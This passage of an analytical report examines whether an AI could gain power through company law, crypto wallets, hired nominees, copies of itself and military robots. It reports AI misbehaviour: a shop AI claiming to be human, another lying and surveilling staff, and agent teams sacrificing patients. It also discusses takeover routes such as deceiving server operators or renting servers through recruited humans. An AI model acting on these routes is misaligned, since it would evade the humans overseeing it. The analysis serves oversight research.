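Tony Rost objects in his Regulatory Review article that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review. But a legislature can repeal these statutes by an ordinary vote. They show what politicians want now, and would stop an AI from gaining recognition only as long as politicians still wanted them to.

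The Utah law also does not cover who may run a company. Ohio's legislature has considered a bill that would bar AI from owning property and from holding any leadership position in a business, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are registered, already requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. The American limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form popular with small businesses, does not need directors.

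### A company with no members

The owners of an LLC are called members, and they write most of its rules in an operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed using this flexibility to create a company with no members that would give software a legal entity for doing business on its own account.

Suppose a programmer forms an LLC with herself as the only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She transfers the program, its computers and some money to the company, and then resigns. The company is still a legal person and still bound by the agreement, but it has no owner. Nobody has recognised the program as a person, yet it can now buy a house or file a lawsuit through the company. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are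 Already Possible Under American Law*, calls this "basic legal personhood" or something very close to it.

Ann's resignation is the doubtful step. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, and he suggests a fallback in which two companies own each other. Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept either device, since legislators wrote these statutes to give human owners flexibility. The argument is also about the laws of particular American states. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann examines it under Swiss law, which has different rules for companies.

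Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, thought Bayern was right about the law and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) warned that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime, where having nobody to arrest is the greatest advantage. An algorithm could trade and grow rich through a company without anyone knowing it was an algorithm. He doubted that governments could stop this, because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can move their registration to more permissive jurisdictions, and jurisdictions compete for the registration fees.

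Delaware's current plan responds to that warning and also illustrates it. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail and that the law should give AI-run businesses a legal form that makes them visible to officials. An AI agent would manage the daily affairs of an "artificial intelligence company", which could own property, take on debts and go to court. The company would have a single member, human or corporate, who must keep it adequately funded. It would keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. It could not engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

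Delaware would leave out the feature that made Bayern's company remarkable, the absence of any member. But the two people proposing the law warn that autonomous businesses will move offshore if America does not accommodate them, which is the competition between jurisdictions that LoPucki feared. Both have a stake in the scheme. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that one would help run it and the other founded the firm developing it. The lawyer John Jenkins (2026) asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" from liability. The bill exists only as a draft, and Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects legislators to introduce it in 2027.

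Arbel (2026) proposes a similar company that humans own and AIs run, and expects it to make AI behave better. Because the company would own resources the AIs need, such as computing power, the AIs running it would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. The company would then act like a single agent with something to lose, so fines and lawsuits would deter it. That seems plausible for a company that wants to stay in business. However, an AI planning a takeover would also want to build a lasting organisation that owns computers and admits only AIs with matching goals, and fines would not deter it if it didn't expect the courts to survive.

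Legal personhood would therefore help an AI mostly early on, while it was gathering money and staff. Courts can freeze a company's assets as well as enforce its contracts.

### Bank accounts and hired names

Banks are a more immediate obstacle than company law, because they must check their customers' identities. American banks must generally identify at least one human who controls a company before they open its account, so even a company with no members would have to name someone. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued in March 2026 that AI agents cannot pass these checks but can hold cryptocurrency, because anyone with a secret key can create a wallet. He is right about how wallets work, though he had a commercial interest in the argument, since FinTech Weekly (2026) reports that Coinbase had launched wallets for agents the month before.

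An AI can control the coins in a crypto wallet without legally owning them. It can't go to court if someone steals the key, and it has no standing to object if the police seize the coins.

Software can already do nearly all the paperwork for an ordinary account. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, a page from the financial technology firm Meow, describes how a chatbot can form a company and open its account in about fifteen minutes. The chatbot asks four questions, including who the human owner is, and that person has to verify their identity. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that an AI agent obtained a tax number and an insured bank account in May 2026 with no human signature. BlockEden.xyz is a blockchain business, and the story is hard to accept as told. The responsible party on the American tax form must normally be a human with a taxpayer number, so the form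 presumably included some person's details.

A writer in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, suggests that an AI agent could remotely pay a nominee to open a company in person. Criminals have long used nominees in this way. But the nominee would legally control the company's account and could empty it or go to the police.

### Shops with an AI manager

The best-documented trials of AI running a business have involved small shops. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to find stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

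The AI shopkeeper lost money. In Anthropic's account, employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it insisted that it was a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, the companies gave it a newer model and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, but it calls Seymour Cash's performance mixed. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the companies introduced the new model, tools, instructions and roles together, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes.

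Andon Labs then opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with an AI called Luna in charge. An archived copy of the shop's website describes it as the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the human founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed the lease and gave Luna its instructions.

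Luna and its sister systems have some practical authority over people. When an Andon Labs café needed a barista, the AI in charge advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers, all without human help, according to Fortune (2026). The people it hires do the physical work it cannot do. An AI can hire workers without charisma and without hiding that it is an AI, because a company provides the money and the contract, and workers can sue that company if it doesn't pay them.

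But they are employees, and nothing suggests that they would obey an AI against their own interests. Andon Labs has also built in protections for them, which look sensible given Luna's conduct. OECD's incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements by Luna about the store, surveillance of staff and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. California has begun to limit this kind of authority by law. A package of bills that the Governor announced in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) includes restrictions on letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

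In each shop, the humans who set up the trial could overrule the AI or shut it down at any time. Claudius was also much easier to manipulate than a human shopkeeper would have been. The models available at the end of 2026 are far stronger than the one that sold the tungsten cubes, so its bad judgement is weak evidence of what an AI manager could do now. The legal position is still the same, and improvements in AI judgement would not change it.

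### Truth Terminal's money

The closest thing to a rich AI is Truth Terminal, a language model that posts on the social network X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, trained an open model, Llama 70b, on conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Truth Terminal began posting in June 2024, and a venture capitalist sent it $50,000 in cryptocurrency that July. Strangers then created a joke currency, GOAT, based on its posts and gave it some of the coins, and Truth Terminal promoted the currency. When GOAT's total value passed $400 million, Truth Terminal's 1.93 million coins were worth more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia.

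Truth Terminal attracted the money but did not control it, and Ayrey said publicly that he managed the wallet. IQ.wiki explains that under existing law the coins counted as his personal property, with tax consequences for him, and that he set up a foundation to hold them. The BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that he intends the foundation to protect Truth Terminal's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights.

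People gave this AI money knowing that it was an AI, and partly for that reason. Most of them were probably betting on the price of a joke currency and had no wish to serve the AI. One of the currencies based on its posts rose above $1 billion in value and then settled at about $80 million, so such wealth would be unreliable for an agent with long-term plans.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) says its task is to oversee all public contracts, a notorious source of corruption. Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation.

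A week later, Diella addressed parliament from a screen. The speech argued that the constitution mentions duties and accountability but "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended within minutes, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Although Diella had the title of minister, Rama held the power. Analysts cited in Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* say the presidential decree that appointed him also put him in charge of the AI's "creation and functioning". Diella helps draft contract terms, set price limits and check bidders' documents. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault writes that a human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage before they become official.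 The actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying that officials had used her face and voice for Diella without her consent, as Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

The arrangement suits a head of government. A prime minister has to keep human ministers on his side because they can build a following, resign in protest or give evidence against him. Diella can do none of this, so in terms of selectorate theory, its appointment slightly reduces the number of people whose support Rama needs. The precedent is less useful to an AI with its own aims than it looks, because the opposition protested even against a minister that the prime minister controlled.

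### What people say they would accept

Legitimacy depends on what people believe, and the law can change if enough of them come to want an AI in charge. Surveys give very different impressions of how close the public is to wanting that, mostly because their questions differ.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, runs online discussions with people around the world. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that between March and August 2025, participants trusted chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives. CleanTechnica (2026) puts the share who did so at 58%. When asked directly, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

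That is a large minority, but agreeing commits respondents to little. The question asks about competence rather than a right to give orders, and it compares AI with politicians, whom many people distrust. Someone may think that his sister would make better decisions than the mayor without thinking that she has the right to collect taxes. The sample is also small. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that one round had 1,052 participants from 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country.

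American surveys that ask about real decisions find much less enthusiasm:

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount; 64% not much or not at all |
| YouGov, spring 2026 | The same people | How much do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount; 56% not much or not at all |
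| Rutgers, 2026 | US adults | Whether AI should make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority | Fewer than 10% would allow it |

The first two rows come from a YouGov poll (2026) and the third from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Rutgers also found that 72% of Americans had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and that 27% used one every day. Familiarity with AI has evidently not yet made many people willing to be governed by it. A single survey cannot show whether it eventually will, and people's answers may change after living with AI decisions that turn out well.

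Leaders have voiced some of the same reluctance. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. In October 2026, Catholic World News reported, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

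The Pope, like the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, was worried about people hiding behind a machine, a more familiar danger than an AI seeking office for itself. The sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Burnham's appeal and the Pope's remarks are not binding, but they suggest that an AI openly asking for authority would meet opposition from governments and churches as well as voters.

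### Authority and influence

Nearly all of this evidence concerns formal authority to sign, own, appoint and decide. An AI might instead influence the people who have that authority, and then most of these obstacles would not apply. Utah's law forbids courts to recognise an AI as a person, but it doesn't forbid judges to follow an AI's advice. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that 31% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to shape judges' decisions to a large extent. The Rutgers question covered only AI deciding without supervision, so a respondent who answered no might still be content with an official who approved whatever the AI recommended.

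The trials provide little evidence of whether an AI could influence people, because the AI's overseers had chosen to defer to it. Backlund and Petersson wanted to see what Luna would do, so it did not have to persuade them to leave it alone. The experiments in which AI advisers secretly steered people towards worse choices are more relevant. But unlike most people choosing a fitness tracker, a minister has officials, rivals and journalists who may notice bad advice.

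Diella could provide better evidence, since human experts review its recommendations and the system records how it reached them. The most useful figure would be how often the reviewers reject a recommendation. A very low rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that the reviewers had stopped reading them. The government could find out which by secretly including a few recommendations that it knew to be bad.

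## Multi-agent experiments: whether copies of an AI can replace followers

An AI that steers officials or works through a company still depends on people who could stop cooperating. It would need far fewer of them if copies of itself could do their work. Copies need no salary, do not age and might share the original's goals, whereas human allies bargain and change sides.

### The argument for copies

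*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) made an early version of this argument about emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain. Someone could test one emulation exhaustively for loyalty, save it, and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Experience might gradually change a copy's views, so each copy would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the saved version replaced it. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group whose members accept this replacement for the sake of shared aims. He later extended the argument to AI in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

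In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines AI copies of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. He expects such a firm to have no employees who pursue their own interests, though he gives only a 25% chance that his picture is roughly right.

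The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that training fixes an AI's goals in its weights, the numbers that all copies share, so that the instructions and documents each copy reads do not change its goals. The second is that copies recognise and trust one another, and the third is that they can divide up long projects without diverging. Karnofsky does not defend these assumptions, because he asks only what would happen if AI systems did coordinate against humanity.

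### Where a copy's goals come from

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents manage money in a simulated stock market. Only one agent traded at a time, so the experiment tested whether an agent would stick to a goal, not whether agents would cooperate. Each agent had instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 rounds. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the test, had found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its goal, so newer models seem to keep to their goals better.

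The newer models did worse when they took over from another agent. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a game in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal and asked them to play ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

A model's own earlier actions could also keep it from following new instructions. In another test, researchers changed an agent's instructions after 15 rounds, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit unless it could reason at length first, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

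The results show that copies with identical weights can pursue opposite goals, depending on what each copy has read, so two copies working for rival companies would not automatically be on the same side. Because the researchers assigned all of the goals, the results do not show whether a model could also have a deeper aim that instructions do not change.

Shulman's remedy of replacing each copy before its views change is harder to apply to long projects. A fresh copy has no memory of its predecessor's work, so it needs a record, and a record can pass on the drift that replacement was meant to prevent. A short summary might pass on less drift than the full transcripts that Menon and colleagues used, but it would also leave out more of the work.

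### Cooperation without a shared task

Researchers can test whether copies would trust one another only if each agent has something to gain by betraying the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

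A player facing a copy of itself may still have a reason to cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Suppose both would otherwise defect, and let b be the chance that if one player switches to cooperation, the other does too. A player who switches gets 2b points on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so switching is better if b is more than one-half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice does not cause the other's.

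*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this game. The agents had no shared task, and each had its own score. When told nothing about the other player, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Earlier models had been surprisingly cooperative, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. At 100%, six of the nine models always cooperated, while GPT-5.4 mini never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, which suggests that millions of copies may be difficult to coordinate.

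In their written reasoning, all the models weighed their own payoff and seldom mentioned the players' joint welfare. Copies that cooperate for this reason are more like a ruler's self-interested allies than devoted followers, and they might stop cooperating once it stopped benefiting them.

The models were also poor at recognising which models were similar to them. After reading another model's answers and reasoning on a very hard exam, they tended to rate it as highly similar even when most of their answers differed. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated based on similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. An impostor might therefore pass as a copy, although an AI could presumably identify its copies more reliably with passwords or cryptographic signatures.

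In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played against real copies of themselves. Four copies of one model each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied and shared out equally. The copies again had separate scores. Some were told they were playing against themselves, and others only that they were playing against other AI agents.

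Telling copies of a model that they were playing against themselves had different effects depending on the model and its instructions. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to put the common good first contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round when told this. It made no significant difference to copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to maximise their own score. Under that same instruction, copies of Qwen3 contributed more when told, while copies of Llama 4 contributed less.

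These are small games with nothing real at stake, and the models are weaker than the best ones at the end of 2026. The argument that copies can replace followers may get stronger as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations by Anthropic in which more capable models were more sympathetic to the idea that a player should cooperate with its copy. But sharing weights does not seem to automatically make copies loyal to each other.

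### Teams with an assigned task

Most research on teams of AI agents gives the agents a common task, so betrayal rarely comes up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes many of these teams' failures to incompetence, but warns that agents can also pursue their own goals at the group's expense.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents built with seven popular software frameworks and identified 14 ways the teams failed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that these fall into three groups: badly designed teams with unclear roles, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would solve the problem, noting that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically"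 (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

The failures are often hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of them produced no error message, only a plausible but unusable answer. Teams also make poor use of their best members. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that organised themselves did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member, even when they knew which member was the expert, because they compromised instead of deferring to the expert. The problem grew with team size.

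How much a team of agents helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. At best, a team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, on financial analysis that could be split into separate parts. At worst, a team scored 70% lower, on planning in which each step depended on the previous ones. Mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold when a central agent checked their work.

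Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. An AI with plenty of computers would not have to divide its budget this way, but its copies would still lose some information when explaining their work to one another.

The most relevant of these experiments tested whether a team keeps the priorities its members have when working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked a single agent, and then a team of nine copies, to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One copy managed the project and eight wrote code. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

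The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brought the average cost per patient to at least $1,445.

Teams were much more willing than single agents to sacrifice patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker ones. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

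Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility. Each copy kept to its own part of the program, and copies in a team were less likely to test the whole program or to fix the harm they found. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one copy in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code.

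All nine copies had the same weights, yet a priority that was strong in one copy became much weaker in the team. Any aim an AI had of its own might fade in the same way if each copy saw only a small part of the plan. The AI could presumably use the same remedy of a written plan and a copy with the authority to enforce it. Its organisation would then be more like an ordinary human one, with documents that investigators could find.

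### What agent teams achieved in mathematics

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released two papers, totalling 261 pages, that show how well agent teams can work. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), two multi-agent systems running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the results with one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The main paper proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984 about class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in certain number systems. Mathematicians had proved the previous case in 1971.

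A team of agents can therefore now do long and difficult work. But these agents had an assigned task, and mathematics suits them unusually well because a proof can be checked step by step. One of the systems, Cogentic, translated the main theorems and their proofs into the language of Lean, a proof-checking program, and the proofs passed its check. With a program like Lean, copies can build on one another's results without taking them on trust. An AI trying to take power would have to rely on many judgements that no program can check, such as whether a general will keep his promise.

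### One flaw in every copy

The average guess of a thousand human advisers is often better than most of their individual guesses, because they make different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their guesses helps less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 models on rough numerical estimates, in teams of up to 30 agents. About 87% of the squared error came from biases shared by a model's answers. Averaging can remove only the other 13%, however many copies take part. Since the square root of 0.87 is about 0.93, the typical error can fall by only about 7%, and the measured reduction was about 6%.

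Adding copies helped more when only one of them had to find the correct answer. The chance that at least one agent would find it rose by 5 to 20 percentage points as teams grew, but taking the agents' most common answer captured almost none of that gain. An AI could therefore use many copies to search for a flaw in a computer system, where it can test each idea. The copies would help much less in judging whether the time was right for a coup, because they could all be confident and wrong.

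Opponents could exploit this uniformity. Human officers may respond differently to the same bribe, but a message that makes one copy abandon its task would probably work on many others. The developer also has the model's weights and can test thousands of copies to find such a message, whereas a dictator's opponents can't experiment on duplicates of his bodyguards. Shulman saw this kind of testing as a way to make copies trustworthy, but it would be just as useful to someone trying to turn copies against the AI. An AI could reduce the danger by making its copies differ from one another, but they would then lose some of the unity that made them attractive.

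Copies also need computers, and whoever owns the computers can switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way around it. They might deceive the company that runs them about what its servers are doing, or recruit people to rent property and servers for them. The second method requires human allies, whom the copies were supposed to replace. The AI would need fewer allies than a dictator does, but those few could cut the power to every copy on the servers they rented.

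## The state of military and industrial automation

An AI could try to stop people from cutting the power to its servers, but using force has always required other people, and any of them can refuse. President Yoon's commanders, for example, did not carry out his order to drag lawmakers out of parliament. Soldiers can also refuse to fire, drivers can refuse to bring ammunition, and mechanics can refuse to repair the trucks. A robot that fires a gun replaces the soldier, but not the driver or the mechanic.

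### Robots in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how many people machines can replace in combat, because Ukraine is short of soldiers and so has strong reasons to use machines wherever they work.

Drones already do much of the killing in the war in Ukraine. *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (ArmyInform, 2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, claims that Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. Ukraine has an interest in reporting a high number. Russian drones have also changed how Ukraine supplies its own troops. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explains that ordinary vehicles can no longer work near the front, so almost every Ukrainian brigade now has ground robots.

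Ukrainian ground robots carried out 2,900 missions in November 2025 and more than 10,000 in April 2026, according to The Insider, a Russian news site critical of the Kremlin. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 in October 2026, about eleven times the November 2025 figure. Growth may be slowing. Missions rose by about a quarter each month from April to August, when they passed 25,000 according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and by about an eighth each month from August to October. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, since units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment.

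The vast majority of these missions are simple supply runs, and soldiers have to take over when the robots fail. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because Ukraine's General Staff counted only 3,213 Russian ground robots since 2022.

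Some armed robots have fought without infantry beside them. According to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, one with a machine gun reportedly held a position alone for 45 days in late 2025. In February 2026, a Ukrainian regiment used ground robots and drones to clear a Russian strongpoint without sending in soldiers, the Milwaukee Independent reports. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian claims that their forces repelled an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian robots. All of these accounts come from the warring sides, and armies publicise their successes more than their failures.

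The robot that held out for 45 days had a remote operator, and it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Replacing the operator is difficult because, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), navigating a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computers on the robot makes it more expensive, and putting them elsewhere requires a radio link that the enemy can attack.

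A Ukrainian regiment reported a partial solution in November 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* describes a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. The robot still depended on people, because soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to make a three-dimensional model of the terrain.

A fleet of robots also needs spare parts, repair teams and trained operators, as War on the Rocks, a defence publication, points out. Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that Andriy Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander who is enthusiastic about robots, thought they could reduce the need for front-line infantry by up to 30% in 2026. Most of the infantry would still be needed,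 and some of the soldiers freed would presumably become operators and mechanics.

Moving soldiers from trenches to workshops could still help someone who wanted to seize power, because a mechanic may not know what the robots he services will do next, whereas an infantryman can see whom he is about to shoot. A coup is also much easier than a war. A robot that could not survive for long under drone attack might still block the doors of a parliament for an evening. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

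### What a robot worker costs

Armies depend on farms, factories and power stations, so a ruler or an AI that wanted to do without people would also need robots for ordinary manual work. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated the cost of humanoid robots in January 2025, when one cost about $100,000 and factories made perhaps 10,000 a year. Davidson and colleagues summarise his estimate as $18 an hour, possibly falling below $1 after production expands. His assumptions lead to roughly those totals:

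| Cost per hour of work | At 2025 prices | After a thousandfold rise in production |
|---|---|---|
| The robot itself | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | $10.00 | $0.01 |
| Total | about $18 | about $0.80 |

A thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings. Todd assumes that each doubling cuts the price by 20%, as happened with solar power. Multiplying $100,000 by 0.8 ten times gives about $11,000, which he rounds to $10,000. He expects computing to become almost free because algorithms would become about three times as efficient every year over the six years allowed in the table.

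Both totals assume that a robot works day and night for three years. If it worked eight hours a day and maintenance cost the same, the 2025 figure would be about $33. The robots' limited dexterity is a more serious problem. Todd thought robots at the time were barely as dexterous as a toddler, so an hour of a robot's work was worth much less than an hour of a person's. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* also considers full-scale deployment years away. It argues that robots first have to become safe to use without fences, run for longer without stopping, move more skilfully and cost far less.

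Todd thinks factories could produce robots quickly if the robots became good enough. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted car factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year, and Todd guesses that reaching that rate might take less than five years. Without the car factories, output would take about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, even if it doubled every year.

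A commenter on Todd's post thought that even car factories would not help much, because the bottleneck is usually the supply of parts. Carmakers rely on several layers of suppliers, and a humanoid robot needs precise joints that are more like those of surgical robots than like car parts. The commenter expected expansion to take 20 years. This is only one person's guess, but Todd acknowledged that a component such as a sensor might hold up production.

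### Rules that keep a person involved

Governments could require people to take part in decisions about violence even after machines could act without them, but so far they have promised little of this. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 required designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve every shot. China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its definition excludes most of the systems an army might want. Breaking Defense reports that the definition covers only weapons that have no human oversight and cannot be switched off after launch.

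The United States and China have been clearer about nuclear weapons. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use them, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a wider agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. But he also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and he did not explain what counts as major.

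The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants AI to remain under human control, but does not mention weapons or military decisions. Bessent described the military agreement in an interview with CNBC, and more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting.

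The two governments have made more progress on talking to each other in a crisis. In September they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

Even a binding treaty that used Bessent's wording would do little to preserve the old need for many willing people, because involving one person would be enough to comply with it. The treaty would forbid an AI to start a war by itself, but a president could still send robots against his own parliament. A person's involvement can also be slight. The South China Morning Post reports that during the war with Iran, the US military used a system that analysed data and recommended possible operations. An officer who has to approve many such recommendations quickly may hardly examine them.

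### What keeps an AI running

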